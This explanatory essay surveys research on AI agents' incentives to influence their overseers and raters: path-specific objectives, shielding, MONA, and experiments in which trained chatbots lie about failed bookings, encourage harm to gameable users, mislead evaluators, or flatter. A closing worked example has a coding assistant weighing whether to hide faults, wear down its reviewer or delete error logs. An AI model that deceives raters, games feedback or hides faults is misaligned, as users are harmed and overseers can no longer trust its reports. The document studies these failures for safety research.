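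Predicted clicks and current reward functions belong in the first row, and counterfactual reward functions in the last. Another related method is decoupled approval, which Jonathan Uesato and colleagues proposed in 2020. In this method, the agent gets feedback on a different action from the one it takes.

Whichever source the designers use, the values must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly. The values generally can't be measured, and experiments can identify them only for effects over a single step, so the designers otherwise need a simulator or further assumptions about how the causes work. These are hard to get right when $Z$ is a person's beliefs. A poor estimate of how those beliefs would have developed makes the agent plan for a person with different beliefs, but it doesn't bring back the control incentive as long as the agent can't affect the estimate.

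In a small test, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path takes too long and earns a reward of 1. The short path earns 10, but a man is standing on it beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes him in and takes the short path. The path-specific agent calculates its reward as if he would stay where he is, so it has no incentive to push him and takes the long path.

The agent still responds to the overseer's actual position, so if he has already fallen into the river, it takes the short path. The paper describes this flexibility as an advantage, and in many cases it is. But the agent will also benefit from a fall that it caused by accident, and its objective gives it no reason to help him out of the river. When the agent took a random action 10% of the time, it sometimes knocked him in and then used the short path. If pushing him carries a penalty of 11, which the agents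 don't know about, this error-prone agent scores 0.9 on average, compared with 1 for a path-specific agent that makes no errors and −1 for the ordinary agent.

### Influence as a side effect

The main objection to all of these designs is that removing an incentive to influence someone doesn't prevent the influence. Suppose the polarising first post were more popular, with a click rate of 0.6 instead of 0.4. Holding the user's opinion fixed, the path-specific recommender would calculate 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 clicks for this post and 1.0 for the neutral one. It would therefore show the polarising post and polarise half of its users, despite having no control incentive on their opinions.

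*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* acknowledges this and says its method is safe only if the delicate variable is also stable, meaning that an agent with no motive to change it is unlikely to do harm. The recommender simulation is designed to violate this condition. Its users become more interested in the topics they see, and those who click become more likely to come back. All three versions of the path-specific objective slowed the drift in users' preferences without noticeably reducing accuracy. But even random recommendations caused some drift, and an accurate recommender caused more because it kept showing people the topics they already liked.

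The paper suggests that political preferences may be fairly stable, since they already withstand pressure from many directions. That is plausible when the influence is a single newspaper article, but much less so when it is an assistant that someone talks to every day. Stability is also hard to establish, because no number of harmless examples rules out a harmful one, and one harmful example is enough to show that a variable is unstable.

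Designers could instead penalise the agent for any change in the user's opinions. This would discourage side effects, but it would also give the agent a control incentive on the opinions, because it would gain by keeping them unchanged. It might then try to stop the user from reading something persuasive by somebody else, whereas a path-specific agent is indifferent to whether the user reads it.

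Some evidence from language models also suggests that incentives explain only part of the problem. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) tested six frontier models in 13,590 scenarios, varying the instructions, incentives and task difficulty. Instructions and binding incentives had the most effect on how often a model manipulated when it could gain by misrepresenting its own future actions, while task difficulty mattered most when it could gain by misrepresenting a fact. These were incentives within a scenario, not training objectives, so the results don't test any of the designs above. But they make it risky to assume that a model without an incentive to mislead will be harmless.

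### Removing the path or checking for deception

A path-specific objective can also remove too much. Sahbane and colleagues compared it with shielding, in which a monitor checks each policy during training and rejects the unsafe ones. They tested both methods on two small games with a signaller and a target.

In the war game, a weak signaller defends in order to look strong. Applying the path-specific objective meant removing the arrow from the signaller's decision to the target's decision. The signaller could then earn utility only by doing what its type prefers, so it defended if strong and retreated if weak. If nine in ten signallers are strong and the target attacks only those who retreat, honesty lowers the signaller's expected utility only slightly, from 2.9 to 2.8 (0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1). Shielding led to the same honest policy.

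In the other game, the signaller sees a number from 0 to 2 and sends a number to the target, who bets on what the signaller saw. The signaller usually gains when the bet is right, but in one game out of ten it gains more if the target bets on the next number up. Without any safeguard, the signaller learned to lie in a tenth of games and tell the truth in the rest, and the target's best response was still to believe it.

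The path-specific objective failed here. The signaller can earn utility only by influencing the target, so once Sahbane and colleagues removed that influence, every policy was equally good and the signaller learned nothing. The target had to guess, which would make it right a third of the time. It would have done better with even the deceptive signaller, since believing that signaller would make it right 90% of the time. An AI adviser is in much the same position, because it can't help people it has no reason to influence.

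Shielding produced the honest policy in this game too. It starts from a policy the designers know to be safe and searches for a better one. Before adopting a candidate, it checks whether the candidate deceives the target, by Sahbane and colleagues' definition, in any possible setting of the game. A candidate that passes becomes the new standard for comparison. The agent can therefore keep informing the target as long as it doesn't deceive him.

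But shielding leaves the incentive to deceive in place and relies on the check to catch deception. In these games the check tries every setting, so it catches everything that fits the definition of deception. For larger problems, Sahbane and colleagues expect to need sampling, which would make the check incomplete. A search for the best policy that passes an incomplete check may well find one that deceives people in ways the check doesn't cover. The method also needs a safe policy to start from.

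### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, cut the agent's incentives off in time instead of around a particular variable. MONA stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for all the rewards that follow it, so an agent can learn to set up a reward many steps ahead. Under MONA, the action $a$ in state $s$ gets credit only for

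$$r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn to follow long plans, but only plans whose steps look sensible to the overseer.

Farquhar and colleagues use the path criterion to prove that a MONA agent has no control incentive on any later state or reward, whereas an ordinary agent may have one on all of them. The later states include the overseer's future opinions, so an assistant would gain nothing by winning his trust today to get better ratings next month. But the agent does have an incentive to control today's approval, which it could do by making him think that a poor action will turn out well. MONA therefore makes the agent treat the overseer's future opinions as fixed, but not his current approval. Farquhar and colleagues say that it can't prevent sycophancy within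 a single answer.

"MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" reports experiments with language models on two tasks of two steps each, using the same rewards for MONA and ordinary training. In one task, the model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but too easy, followed by code that passed them and did badly on better tests. The MONA model earned less measured reward but wrote better code.

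In the other task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then made a decision from the rewritten version alone. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. After ordinary training, the model described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and used the tone to decide. The MONA model's decisions didn't depend on nationality. But the monitor may not have caused the ordinary model to hide nationality in the tone. When the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, the ordinary model still hid it that way, perhaps because it already tended not to mention it.

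MONA's protection depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. In a variant of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues based approval of the rewritten application on the decision a frozen copy of the model then made. The model in training learned to hint at nationality in ways the frozen copy recognized, and the discrimination returned. An overseer who finishes the task himself to see the result can have the same problem, because the agent gains by nudging him into completing its trick. Asking a prediction market doesn't necessarily help either, since traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly bet that the agent will score well. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise never basing approval on what actually happened after the action. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reproduces one of their environments, a grid in which an agent can block the camera that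 monitors it, to study how the method of constructing approval affects MONA's protection.

An overseer who never sees results has to judge actions by how promising they look, which makes him easier to mislead. In another 2025 paper, Liang and colleagues take the opposite approach to sycophancy and recommend showing raters a simulation of the consequences before they give feedback. Farquhar and colleagues reply that this would bring back tricks that take several steps, and that designers should deal with single-step deception by other means. Which risk is greater probably depends on the system, since an agent that works for weeks has many more chances to set something up in advance than a chatbot that answers isolated questions.

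Short-sighted training also limits what an agent can achieve. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, played a move that experts at first thought was a blunder, and an overseer would very likely not have approved it in advance. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time, and presented it as preparation for much more capable ones.

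MONA assumes that agents trained on short-term rewards will behave short-sightedly. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) offers some support for this. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, came closest to optimal planning when trained on final outcomes and to a rule that looks only one step ahead when trained on one-step rewards. They moved towards planning as the training gave actions credit for later rewards. But MONA removes only the incentive that reinforcement learning provides. Farquhar and colleagues warn that a model might still pursue a longer scheme because of a character it acquired elsewhere in its training.

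Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, leave the incentive in place. They label each training example with a description of how reliable its feedback is, and after training they tell the model that a highly reliable monitor is evaluating it. The model behaved better than one trained directly on the same feedback in both settings they tried, one where the feedback rewarded bias and one where it rewarded agreement with the user. The approach relies on the model generalising from weak raters to a careful one that appeared rarely or never in its training. During training, the model can still get more reward by pleasing a rater described as unreliable.

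## Experiments on AI systems that influence the people who rate them

Experiments can help show whether the causal links that a fixed-overseer diagram leaves out exist in practice. For a language model to have a control incentive on its rater's beliefs, what it writes must change those beliefs, and the change must affect its reward in training. Persuasion experiments test whether people change their minds, and studies of reward models test what training rewards. A few experiments cover the whole path by training a model on ratings and observing how it then treats people. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) similarly treats a system's incentive and ability to deceive as separate conditions.

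### Training on simulated thumbs-up

Companies can train chatbots on free thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what this might teach a chatbot in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In each round, the chatbot talked to simulated users played by another language model, which also rated the replies. The researchers then trained the chatbot towards the best-rated conversations and away from the worst. The conversations lasted only one or two turns.

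| Setting | The simulated user | What the chatbot learned | What it acts through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewards support | To encourage him | What he already wants |
| Booking | Can't see that the booking tool has failed | To claim that it worked, or to talk him out of the trip | His beliefs, and perhaps his wish to travel |
| Advice | Is unsure about trying something harmful, and gives higher ratings later if he tries it | To leave out the drawbacks | His beliefs, then his actions and experience |
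| Politics | Reveals his opinion in his question | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion | What he already thinks |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters learned it too. Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected harmful behaviour, so the results show that this kind of training can produce it, but not how often it does.

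The chatbot's lies about bookings earned good ratings because the user rated it before he could discover that he had no ticket. An analyst who modeled the user's beliefs as fixed would not have predicted these lies. But he could have predicted the chatbot's behaviour in the therapy and politics settings, where it didn't need to change the user's mind because the user already rewarded the wrong answers.

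### When only 2% of users can be gamed

Most people who ask a chatbot for help with a drug problem probably wouldn't reward it for encouraging their drug use. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. Some were "gameable", meaning that harmful behaviour could win their approval, and the rest preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harm with those users and to treat the others appropriately. The background information described the gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held without these descriptions.

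Even a small minority of gameable users can matter. Suppose 2% of users are gameable, and encouragement raises their ratings by 1 and lowers everyone else's by 1. A chatbot that encouraged everybody would lower its average rating by 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96. If it could recognise the gameable users and encouraged only them, its average rating would rise by 0.02. An analyst who assumed every user responds in the average way would wrongly conclude that encouragement never raises the average rating.

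Paid raters are harder to target because a model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. Williams and colleagues note that this protection weakens when the raters are the ones talking to the model, since they may reveal something about themselves.

A chatbot that misbehaves with so few people is also hard to catch. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the chatbot trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same as the original model. Williams and colleagues also had a similar chatbot, trained with 10% gameable users, write out its reasoning before it replied. In that reasoning, it nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. The researchers caution that such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, but the result suggests that checking the reasoning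 for stated bad intentions would miss much of the problem.

### Safety training and filters

Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting. But they improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those tests might think the safety training had worked.

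The researchers also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove conversations it classified as harmful before the chatbot could learn from them. They tried a general instruction, a list of principles, a five-point harm scale, and a version that trained the chatbot against the rejected conversations instead of discarding them. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best.

In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from claiming that a failed booking had succeeded. The chatbot instead learned to discourage the user from travelling, for example by asking whether he really wanted to go to New York in such weather. This is harder for a judge to object to, because a helpful travel agent might ask the same question. The filter blocked one way of using the user's beliefs to get a good rating, but the chatbot still had an incentive to find others.

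In the therapy setting, the filter recognised and removed most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned to give harmful advice from the borderline cases that remained.

### Feedback gaming and feedback tampering

Williams and colleagues call this behaviour "feedback gaming". *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* had distinguished tampering, which modifies the process that calculates reward, from exploiting a flaw in that process. Williams and colleagues think "tampering" fits deeper and more lasting changes, such as changes to a user's preferences or values. Their simulated users rated in flawed ways from the start, and the chatbot learned to exploit those flaws.

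They accept that the mathematics could describe the behaviour as either gaming or tampering. If the user's feedback is $F = f(P, B)$, where $P$ is his preferences and $B$ his beliefs about the work, a system that games the feedback leaves $P$ and the response rule $f$ unchanged and finds answers that score well under them. Tampering in the narrower sense changes $P$ or $f$, so it can also affect how he rates later answers. A researcher could tell the two apart by showing the user an unrelated answer afterwards and checking whether he rates it as he would have before. Under the earlier, broader definition of feedback tampering, the lies about bookings also count.

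This distinction affects which remedy will work. Designers can protect a user's preferences by calculating reward as if they never changed, but this does not help the therapy user, because the chatbot exploits the preferences he already had.

These experiments provide little evidence about lasting changes. Williams and colleagues also tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, but the training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase much. They blame their training method and expect better methods to make long-term manipulation more effective.

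### Simulated users who never learn

A simulated user can act as a fixed response rule. A real customer who arrived at the airport without a ticket would stop trusting the booking assistant and might warn others, but the simulated customer starts each conversation with the same instructions and the same trust. The experiment represents a short-term influence on beliefs but leaves out how people would respond to the chatbot's whole policy, so it may overstate how long lying would keep earning high ratings.

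*PRISM-X* (2026) compared conversations with real and simulated users. Real users were less sycophantic than the models they talked to, while simulated users were more sycophantic. Simulated users also sought a personal relationship with the model at a high, steady rate regardless of how it responded, whereas real users and models influenced each other. A chatbot trained on simulated users may therefore learn to handle people who are unusually easy to please and slow to react.

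The simulated users in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) are even more rigid. In one setting, a frozen language model plays an encouraging learner who accepts refusals without objection and praises every answer, though the wording of his praise depends on the answer. A model can't gain more approval by manipulating him, so any harm from this kind of training must have another cause.

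Williams and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test real users, because doing so would have been expensive and, in these settings, ethically difficult. They argue that their simulation needs to be realistic only for a small minority, since the chatbot can learn to target 2% of users. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that such training is dangerous, but it is less helpful for predicting what would happen over months of use, because even gullible users learn from experience.

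### Human evaluators who were paid to be right

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used real people as evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard method of training a language model to give answers that people rate highly. Wen and colleagues asked the evaluators to check work a model produced before and after this training, without telling them which version had produced it.

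In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests. Evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct judgements. One version of the question-answering model was trained with rewards based on earlier human judgements of similar arguments, and another with rewards based on general preferences between chatbot answers.

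| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong work that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The training barely improved the accuracy of the work, but evaluators approved more of it. In the first row, their judgments became less accurate than coin tosses. They used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the programs after the training than before, so they weren't careless. The error rate also rose for most evaluators, so a few gullible ones can't explain the result.

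The trained model invented more convincing evidence, quoted selectively from the passage and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Its programs were harder to read, which made evaluators rely on their own tests, and its faulty programs often passed all of those tests. When Wen and colleagues instead trained a model on whether its work was correct, it misled evaluators far less often when it was wrong. This comparison is the best evidence that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the problem.

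The study is relevant to the arrow from a model's work to its overseer's beliefs, but the evaluators gave no feedback during training. The reward for the questions came from a separate model that imitated earlier human ratings. The reward for the programs came from passing the two simplest available tests, which Wen and colleagues chose because people tended to write simple tests. A diagram of the training objective would therefore have no path from the model's work through the evaluators' beliefs to its reward. An analyst could correctly conclude that the model had no control incentive on those beliefs, even though its work misled the evaluators.

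The model misled its human raters as a side effect of satisfying a reward model that stood in for them and had similar weaknesses. Carey and colleagues warned about this problem with proxies. To know whether RLHF will produce a model that misleads people, developers therefore have to ask what their reward model has in common with a person, as well as whether a person is in the training loop.

Wen and colleagues studied only two tasks, with small models and evaluators who had little time. Experts with a whole day might have done much better. But a method for detecting deception from a model's internal activity did little better than chance on these models, even though it had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code. Developers therefore can't assume that a detector tested on models trained to deceive will catch deception that training produces unintentionally.

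### Rewards for agreement

Sycophancy offers a more direct way to examine what training rewards. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) studied reward models, which learn from human comparisons to predict which answers people will prefer. For each prompt in which a user suggested a wrong answer, the researchers generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the replies that agreed had a higher average score.

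They also worked out how such scores change a model's behaviour. Suppose the model originally agrees with probability $p$. In an idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each reply by a weight that grows with its reward, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If the average weight is $m_1$ for replies that agree and $m_0$ for those that correct the user, the probability of agreement changes by

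$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}.$$

For example, suppose the model agrees with the user 20% of the time and replies that agree have twice the average weight of corrections. The probability of agreement then rises by 0.2 × 0.8 / 1.2, or about 13 percentage points, to 33%. If the model originally agreed 1% of the time, the probability would rise to about 2%. The same bias in the reward therefore increases agreement more when the model is unsure whether to correct the user.

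To test the prediction, Shapira and colleagues had a model generate several replies and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of replies increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward model had scored agreement higher and fell on the others. They also cite OpenAI, which attributed a decline in its model's behaviour to giving too much weight to short-term preferences.

This is strong evidence that training can reward agreement, but it doesn't show that agreement changes anyone's mind. A rater may share the user's mistake or prefer a supportive answer. Either way, the answer affects the rater's feedback without changing their beliefs about the subject or their preferences. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is worse when users rate answers to their own questions, since they then reward agreement with themselves. They haven't tested this, but if they are right,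 training on users' feedback will encourage more sycophancy than training on feedback from independent raters.

The proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. In theory, this can keep training from increasing sycophancy while changing the resulting model as little as possible. It requires detecting agreement reliably, which is difficult when a reply endorses a view through selective framing rather than explicitly. A model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

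### Real users' reactions

Companies that have trained models on real users' reactions report milder problems than those in the simulations. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a model rewarded for replies likely to receive a "Love" reaction. The share of its replies containing the word "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% with moderate training and 2.8% with aggressive training, and the aggressively trained model sometimes said goodbye repeatedly.

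*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of developing chatbots for a live service, suggests why a chatbot might gain reward by saying "bye" even if this has no effect on the user's feelings. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and goodnights are common. A reward model trained on these reactions can learn to score goodbyes highly, as if they were the reason users were pleased. This error is the reverse of leaving an arrow out of a causal diagram, because the reward model in effect adds an influence that may not exist.

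The developers also found that users often skipped the thumbs-up when the chatbot asked a clarifying question, so their model of user reactions favoured long answers over questions. They concluded that predicted reactions were unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning and used them only as extra scores when choosing among candidate replies. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) instead predicts several kinds of user behaviour over different periods, so developers can see which one a model is exploiting.

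These reports come from real services, but they measure what the models wrote, not what users came to believe. Developers can also notice a rise in goodbyes much more easily than a lie that users accept, so the milder results may partly reflect what developers can see.

### How much AI can change people's minds

The best evidence that AI systems can influence people comes from experiments unrelated to training. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after an AI system or a human tried to persuade them in a text conversation. A comparison group chatted about a nonpolitical topic.

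AI systems moved people's opinions by about 13 points relative to that group. Elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, moved opinions by 8.3 points after preparing in advance, and by 9.7 after coaching from a tool that showed them what the AI would have said. Professional canvassers moved them by 6.9 points, and randomly chosen members of the public by 4.7. No individual human had a higher estimated effect than the AI.

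The advantage seems to come from how much information the AI can provide. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but only 12 when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length. Under those limits, it did no better than the coached debaters. The claims didn't have to be true to be persuasive, and people could barely tell when their partner was making things up. This suggests that an overseer would be safer if the system he rates had to write briefly and slowly, although it might also be less useful.

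In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Those who talked to an AI gave about 21 pence more than the comparison group, while those who talked to professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more. So the effect extended beyond survey answers to actual donations, though each person had at most £1 at stake.

The results support drawing an arrow from an AI system's messages to people's attitudes, which mix beliefs and preferences that the survey didn't try to separate. But the researchers had instructed the AI to persuade, and it gained nothing when people changed their minds, so the experiments don't show that training would give a system an incentive to persuade its raters. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which extends tests from the model card of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, measures how well a model manipulates people separately from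 how often it tries. Its experiments cover public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India. But how often a model tries to manipulate people doesn't show whether its training rewarded manipulation, since it could have learned to do this from the text it was trained on.

Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with the participants in September 2026. Among those who answered the policy questions again, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months.

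Chatbot users usually give their ratings right away, when any influence on them is probably near its strongest, so a short-lived change of mind is enough for feedback gaming. Feedback tampering in Williams and colleagues' narrower sense requires a change that lasts until later ratings, and a single conversation seems to have only a small lasting effect. But many people talk to the same assistant every day, and Hackenburg and colleagues call for experiments on whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or strengthen it.

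## Testing a no-incentive verdict against a finer model of the overseer

An analyst who has drawn an overseer as fixed can test the resulting no-incentive verdict by restoring the missing arrows and checking whether the verdict survives. The check has five steps:

1. List the overseer's variables and decide how to measure each one.
2. For each missing arrow from the agent's decision to one of those variables, write down the factual claim that its absence makes.
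3. Add every arrow whose claim might be false, and apply the path criterion again.
4. Where a path appears, estimate whether an optimal agent would gain by using it.
5. Change the agent's objective, change who sees what, or narrow the verdict. After a change to the system, return to step 1, because the repair may have created a new path.

Suppose an AI coding assistant submits changes to a company's software. A reviewer approves or rejects each change, and the assistant earns a reward of 1 for each approval. The numbers in this example are invented. In the analyst's first diagram, the assistant's decision affects the change, and the change and the reviewer's standards determine whether he approves it. No arrow leads into the standards, so the analyst concludes that the assistant has no control incentive on them.

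### What the missing arrows claim

Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to make sure they know how to measure and intervene on each variable. "Standards" is too vague by itself, but the company could measure the reviewer's standards by occasionally slipping the same test changes into his work and counting how many he approves. It could alter them by giving him a stricter checklist.

| Missing arrow from the assistant's decision to | What its absence claims | How to check the claim |
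|---|---|---|
| The reviewer's standards | Nothing the assistant submits affects what he will accept later | Compare his verdicts on the test changes over time |
| His beliefs about the change | He judges the code correctly however the assistant presents it | Plant known faults and vary the summary |
| His approval, directly | Flattery and time pressure make no difference | Send the same change with different messages |
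| The recorded approval | The assistant can't approve its own work | Read the system's permissions |

Reading the system's design can settle only the claim about recorded approvals. Suppose the company checks the design and also limits the assistant to a short technical summary, which leaves little room for flattery or pressure. When the analyst adds the arrows to the reviewer's beliefs and standards, one path runs through his beliefs to his approval of the same change, and another runs through his standards to his approval of later changes. The diagram therefore admits a control incentive on both his beliefs and his standards.

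### Whether an optimal assistant would use the paths

This week the assistant submits ten changes, and the same reviewer will judge $N$ more afterwards. It can make this week's changes tidy or sprawling. The reviewer approves 80% of tidy changes and 70% of sprawling ones. But there is a 40% chance that a week of sprawling code wears him down, after which he approves 95% of whatever he sees. His average approval rate for later changes is then 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.86, instead of 0.8. The assistant's gain from a sprawling week is

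$$(7 + 0.86N) - (8 + 0.8N) = 0.06N - 1,$$

which is positive if he will judge at least 17 later changes.

Now take a separate case, in which the assistant has noticed a fault in a change and can't fix it in time. If it mentions the fault, the reviewer approves the change with probability 0.3, and if it keeps quiet, with probability 0.8. Half of all hidden faults surface after release. When one does, he becomes suspicious and approves 72% of later changes instead of 80%. The gain from hiding the fault is therefore

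$$0.5 - 0.5 \times 0.08N = 0.5 - 0.04N.$$

| Later changes for the same reviewer | Gain from a sprawling week | Gain from hiding a fault |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| 10 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| 15 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 50 | 2.0 | −1.5 |

The assistant gains from wearing down a reviewer only if they work together for a long time, and from deceiving him only if they work together briefly. Rotating reviewers to protect their standards would therefore strengthen the assistant's incentive to hide faults. An analyst who had added only the arrow to the reviewer's standards would probably have recommended rotation.

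### Changing the objective, the information or the claim

The company could deduct $c$ from the assistant's reward whenever an undisclosed fault surfaces. Even with no later changes to consider, the assistant would then gain 0.5 − 0.5$c$ by hiding a fault, which is negative for any $c$ above 1. But it would also gain by keeping faults from surfacing, for instance by removing the error logs that expose them, so the analyst has to add the logs to the diagram and test again. To protect the reviewer's standards, the company could score later changes by the standards he started with, as in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*.

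Another option is to change who sees the system's output. Stuart Armstrong proposed this for question-answering systems, whose predictions can cause the outcomes they predict. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) gives the example of a respected system whose prediction that a company will go bankrupt scares off investors. In Armstrong's design, a coin toss decides whether people read each answer, and the system is rewarded for a correct answer only if nobody read it. The system therefore never has both a reason to influence the world and a way to do so.

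The coding company could similarly reward the assistant only for changes that it withholds from the reviewer and scores with hidden tests. The assistant would then gain nothing by wearing him down or hiding faults from him. But tests can't measure everything a reviewer can judge, such as whether the next programmer will understand the code.

If the company changes nothing, the analyst should narrow the verdict. On these estimates, an optimal assistant won't wear the reviewer down as long as he judges at most 16 later changes.

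### A fine enough diagram flags almost everything

The obvious objection to this procedure is that an assistant can affect nearly everything about the person reading its work, including his mood, trust and fatigue. These all affect approval, so a detailed enough diagram will have a path through almost every one of them.

The path criterion excludes variables that the assistant can't affect, such as the work that other teams send its reviewer if it has no influence on those teams. For other variables, a path shows only that a control incentive is possible, and the incentive may be too weak to change what the assistant does. With ten later changes, the best policy is to write tidy code, which earns 8 + 8 = 16. If the reviewer's standards alone responded as they would to a sprawling week, the assistant would earn 8 + 8.6 = 16.6. The two totals differ, so by the formal definition the assistant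 has a control incentive on his standards, even though it leaves them alone. The analyst should therefore rank the flagged variables by the assistant's potential net gain from a policy that uses them.

Small gains should be assessed together, because they can add up to an incentive even when none is large enough alone. Suppose a sprawling week also makes the reviewer too busy to consult a security expert, which raises later approvals by another six percentage points. With ten later changes, each effect is worth 0.6, less than the 1 that the assistant loses from a sprawling week. Together they are worth 1.2, so the assistant writes sprawling code. An analyst who tested the arrows one at a time would have concluded that neither creates an incentive.

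### When more detail isn't enough

A causal model may also lack a path because of how the designers obtained one of its functions. Suppose the company switches from rewarding real approvals to rewarding approvals predicted by a separate model. The reviewer's later standards are no longer on a path to reward. But if the company trained the predictor on approvals from worn-down reviewers, the predictor would have learned to score a sprawling week highly.

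Kenton and colleagues raise this problem for the recommender that earns reward for predicted clicks. Its graph is the same however the designers obtained the predictions. But if they trained the click model on past user data, the recommender's policy depends on how people react to posts, and Kenton and colleagues interpret this dependence as a sign of goal-directed influence. They conclude that an analyst can trust the path test only when no mechanism except a decision rule depends on another mechanism. The coding company therefore has to check where its approval model came from, as well as what inputs the model takes.

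Extra detail can even produce a false verdict. In actor-critic learning, a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and an actor chooses actions using those predictions. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano questioned the reliability of incentive analysis because of an apparently reasonable diagram of such a system, which treats only the critic as an agent. In that diagram, neither the state of the world nor the reward lies on a path from the critic's decision to its utility, so the system seems to have no incentive to influence either. Kenton and colleagues point out that this conclusion is wrong and that a coarser diagram with a single agent gives the right answer. An analyst whose coding assistant consists of several models should probably start by treating them as one agent.

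### Teaching and manipulation can have the same diagram

Suppose the assistant could instead spend part of the week explaining an unfamiliar library to the reviewer. It would again lose one approval now and raise his later approval rate to 86%. The path and the expected reward are the same as for wearing him down, so the company can't use either to tell which behavior it should welcome.

The company can compare them only if it also represents whether the code is sound. Suppose 80% of changes are sound.

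| Reviewer | Approves sound changes | Approves faulty changes | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90% | 40% | 80% |
| After the explanation | 100% | 30% | 86% |
| After a sprawling week, on average | 92% | 62% | 86% |

The explanation makes the overseer's judgements more accurate, while the week of sprawling changes makes him approve more changes, whether or not they are faulty. An audit of faulty changes would reveal this difference, but the approval rate doesn't.

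A definition of intention doesn't separate the two either. Ward and colleagues describe a recommender whose user watches both content that suits his taste and addictive content. Showing him either kind is an optimal policy, and in both cases the recommender intends him to watch. The analyst also needs a definition of false belief, such as the one Sahbane and colleagues use, to call influence deceptive. Whether it is manipulative depends on whether the reviewer knows what is happening and would agree to it. An assistant could improve a reviewer's accuracy by making him afraid of missing a fault, and this wouldn't count against it in the audit.

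### Learning the arrows from experiments

The numbers for a real reviewer would be hard to obtain, but Kenton and colleagues describe a way to find the arrows by experiment. The experimenter holds all but two variables fixed, varies one of the two, and sees whether the other responds. Repeating this for every pair recovers the whole graph. To test the arrow to standards, the company could randomly assign some reviewers a week of tidy changes and others a week of sprawling ones, then ask all of them to judge the same test change.

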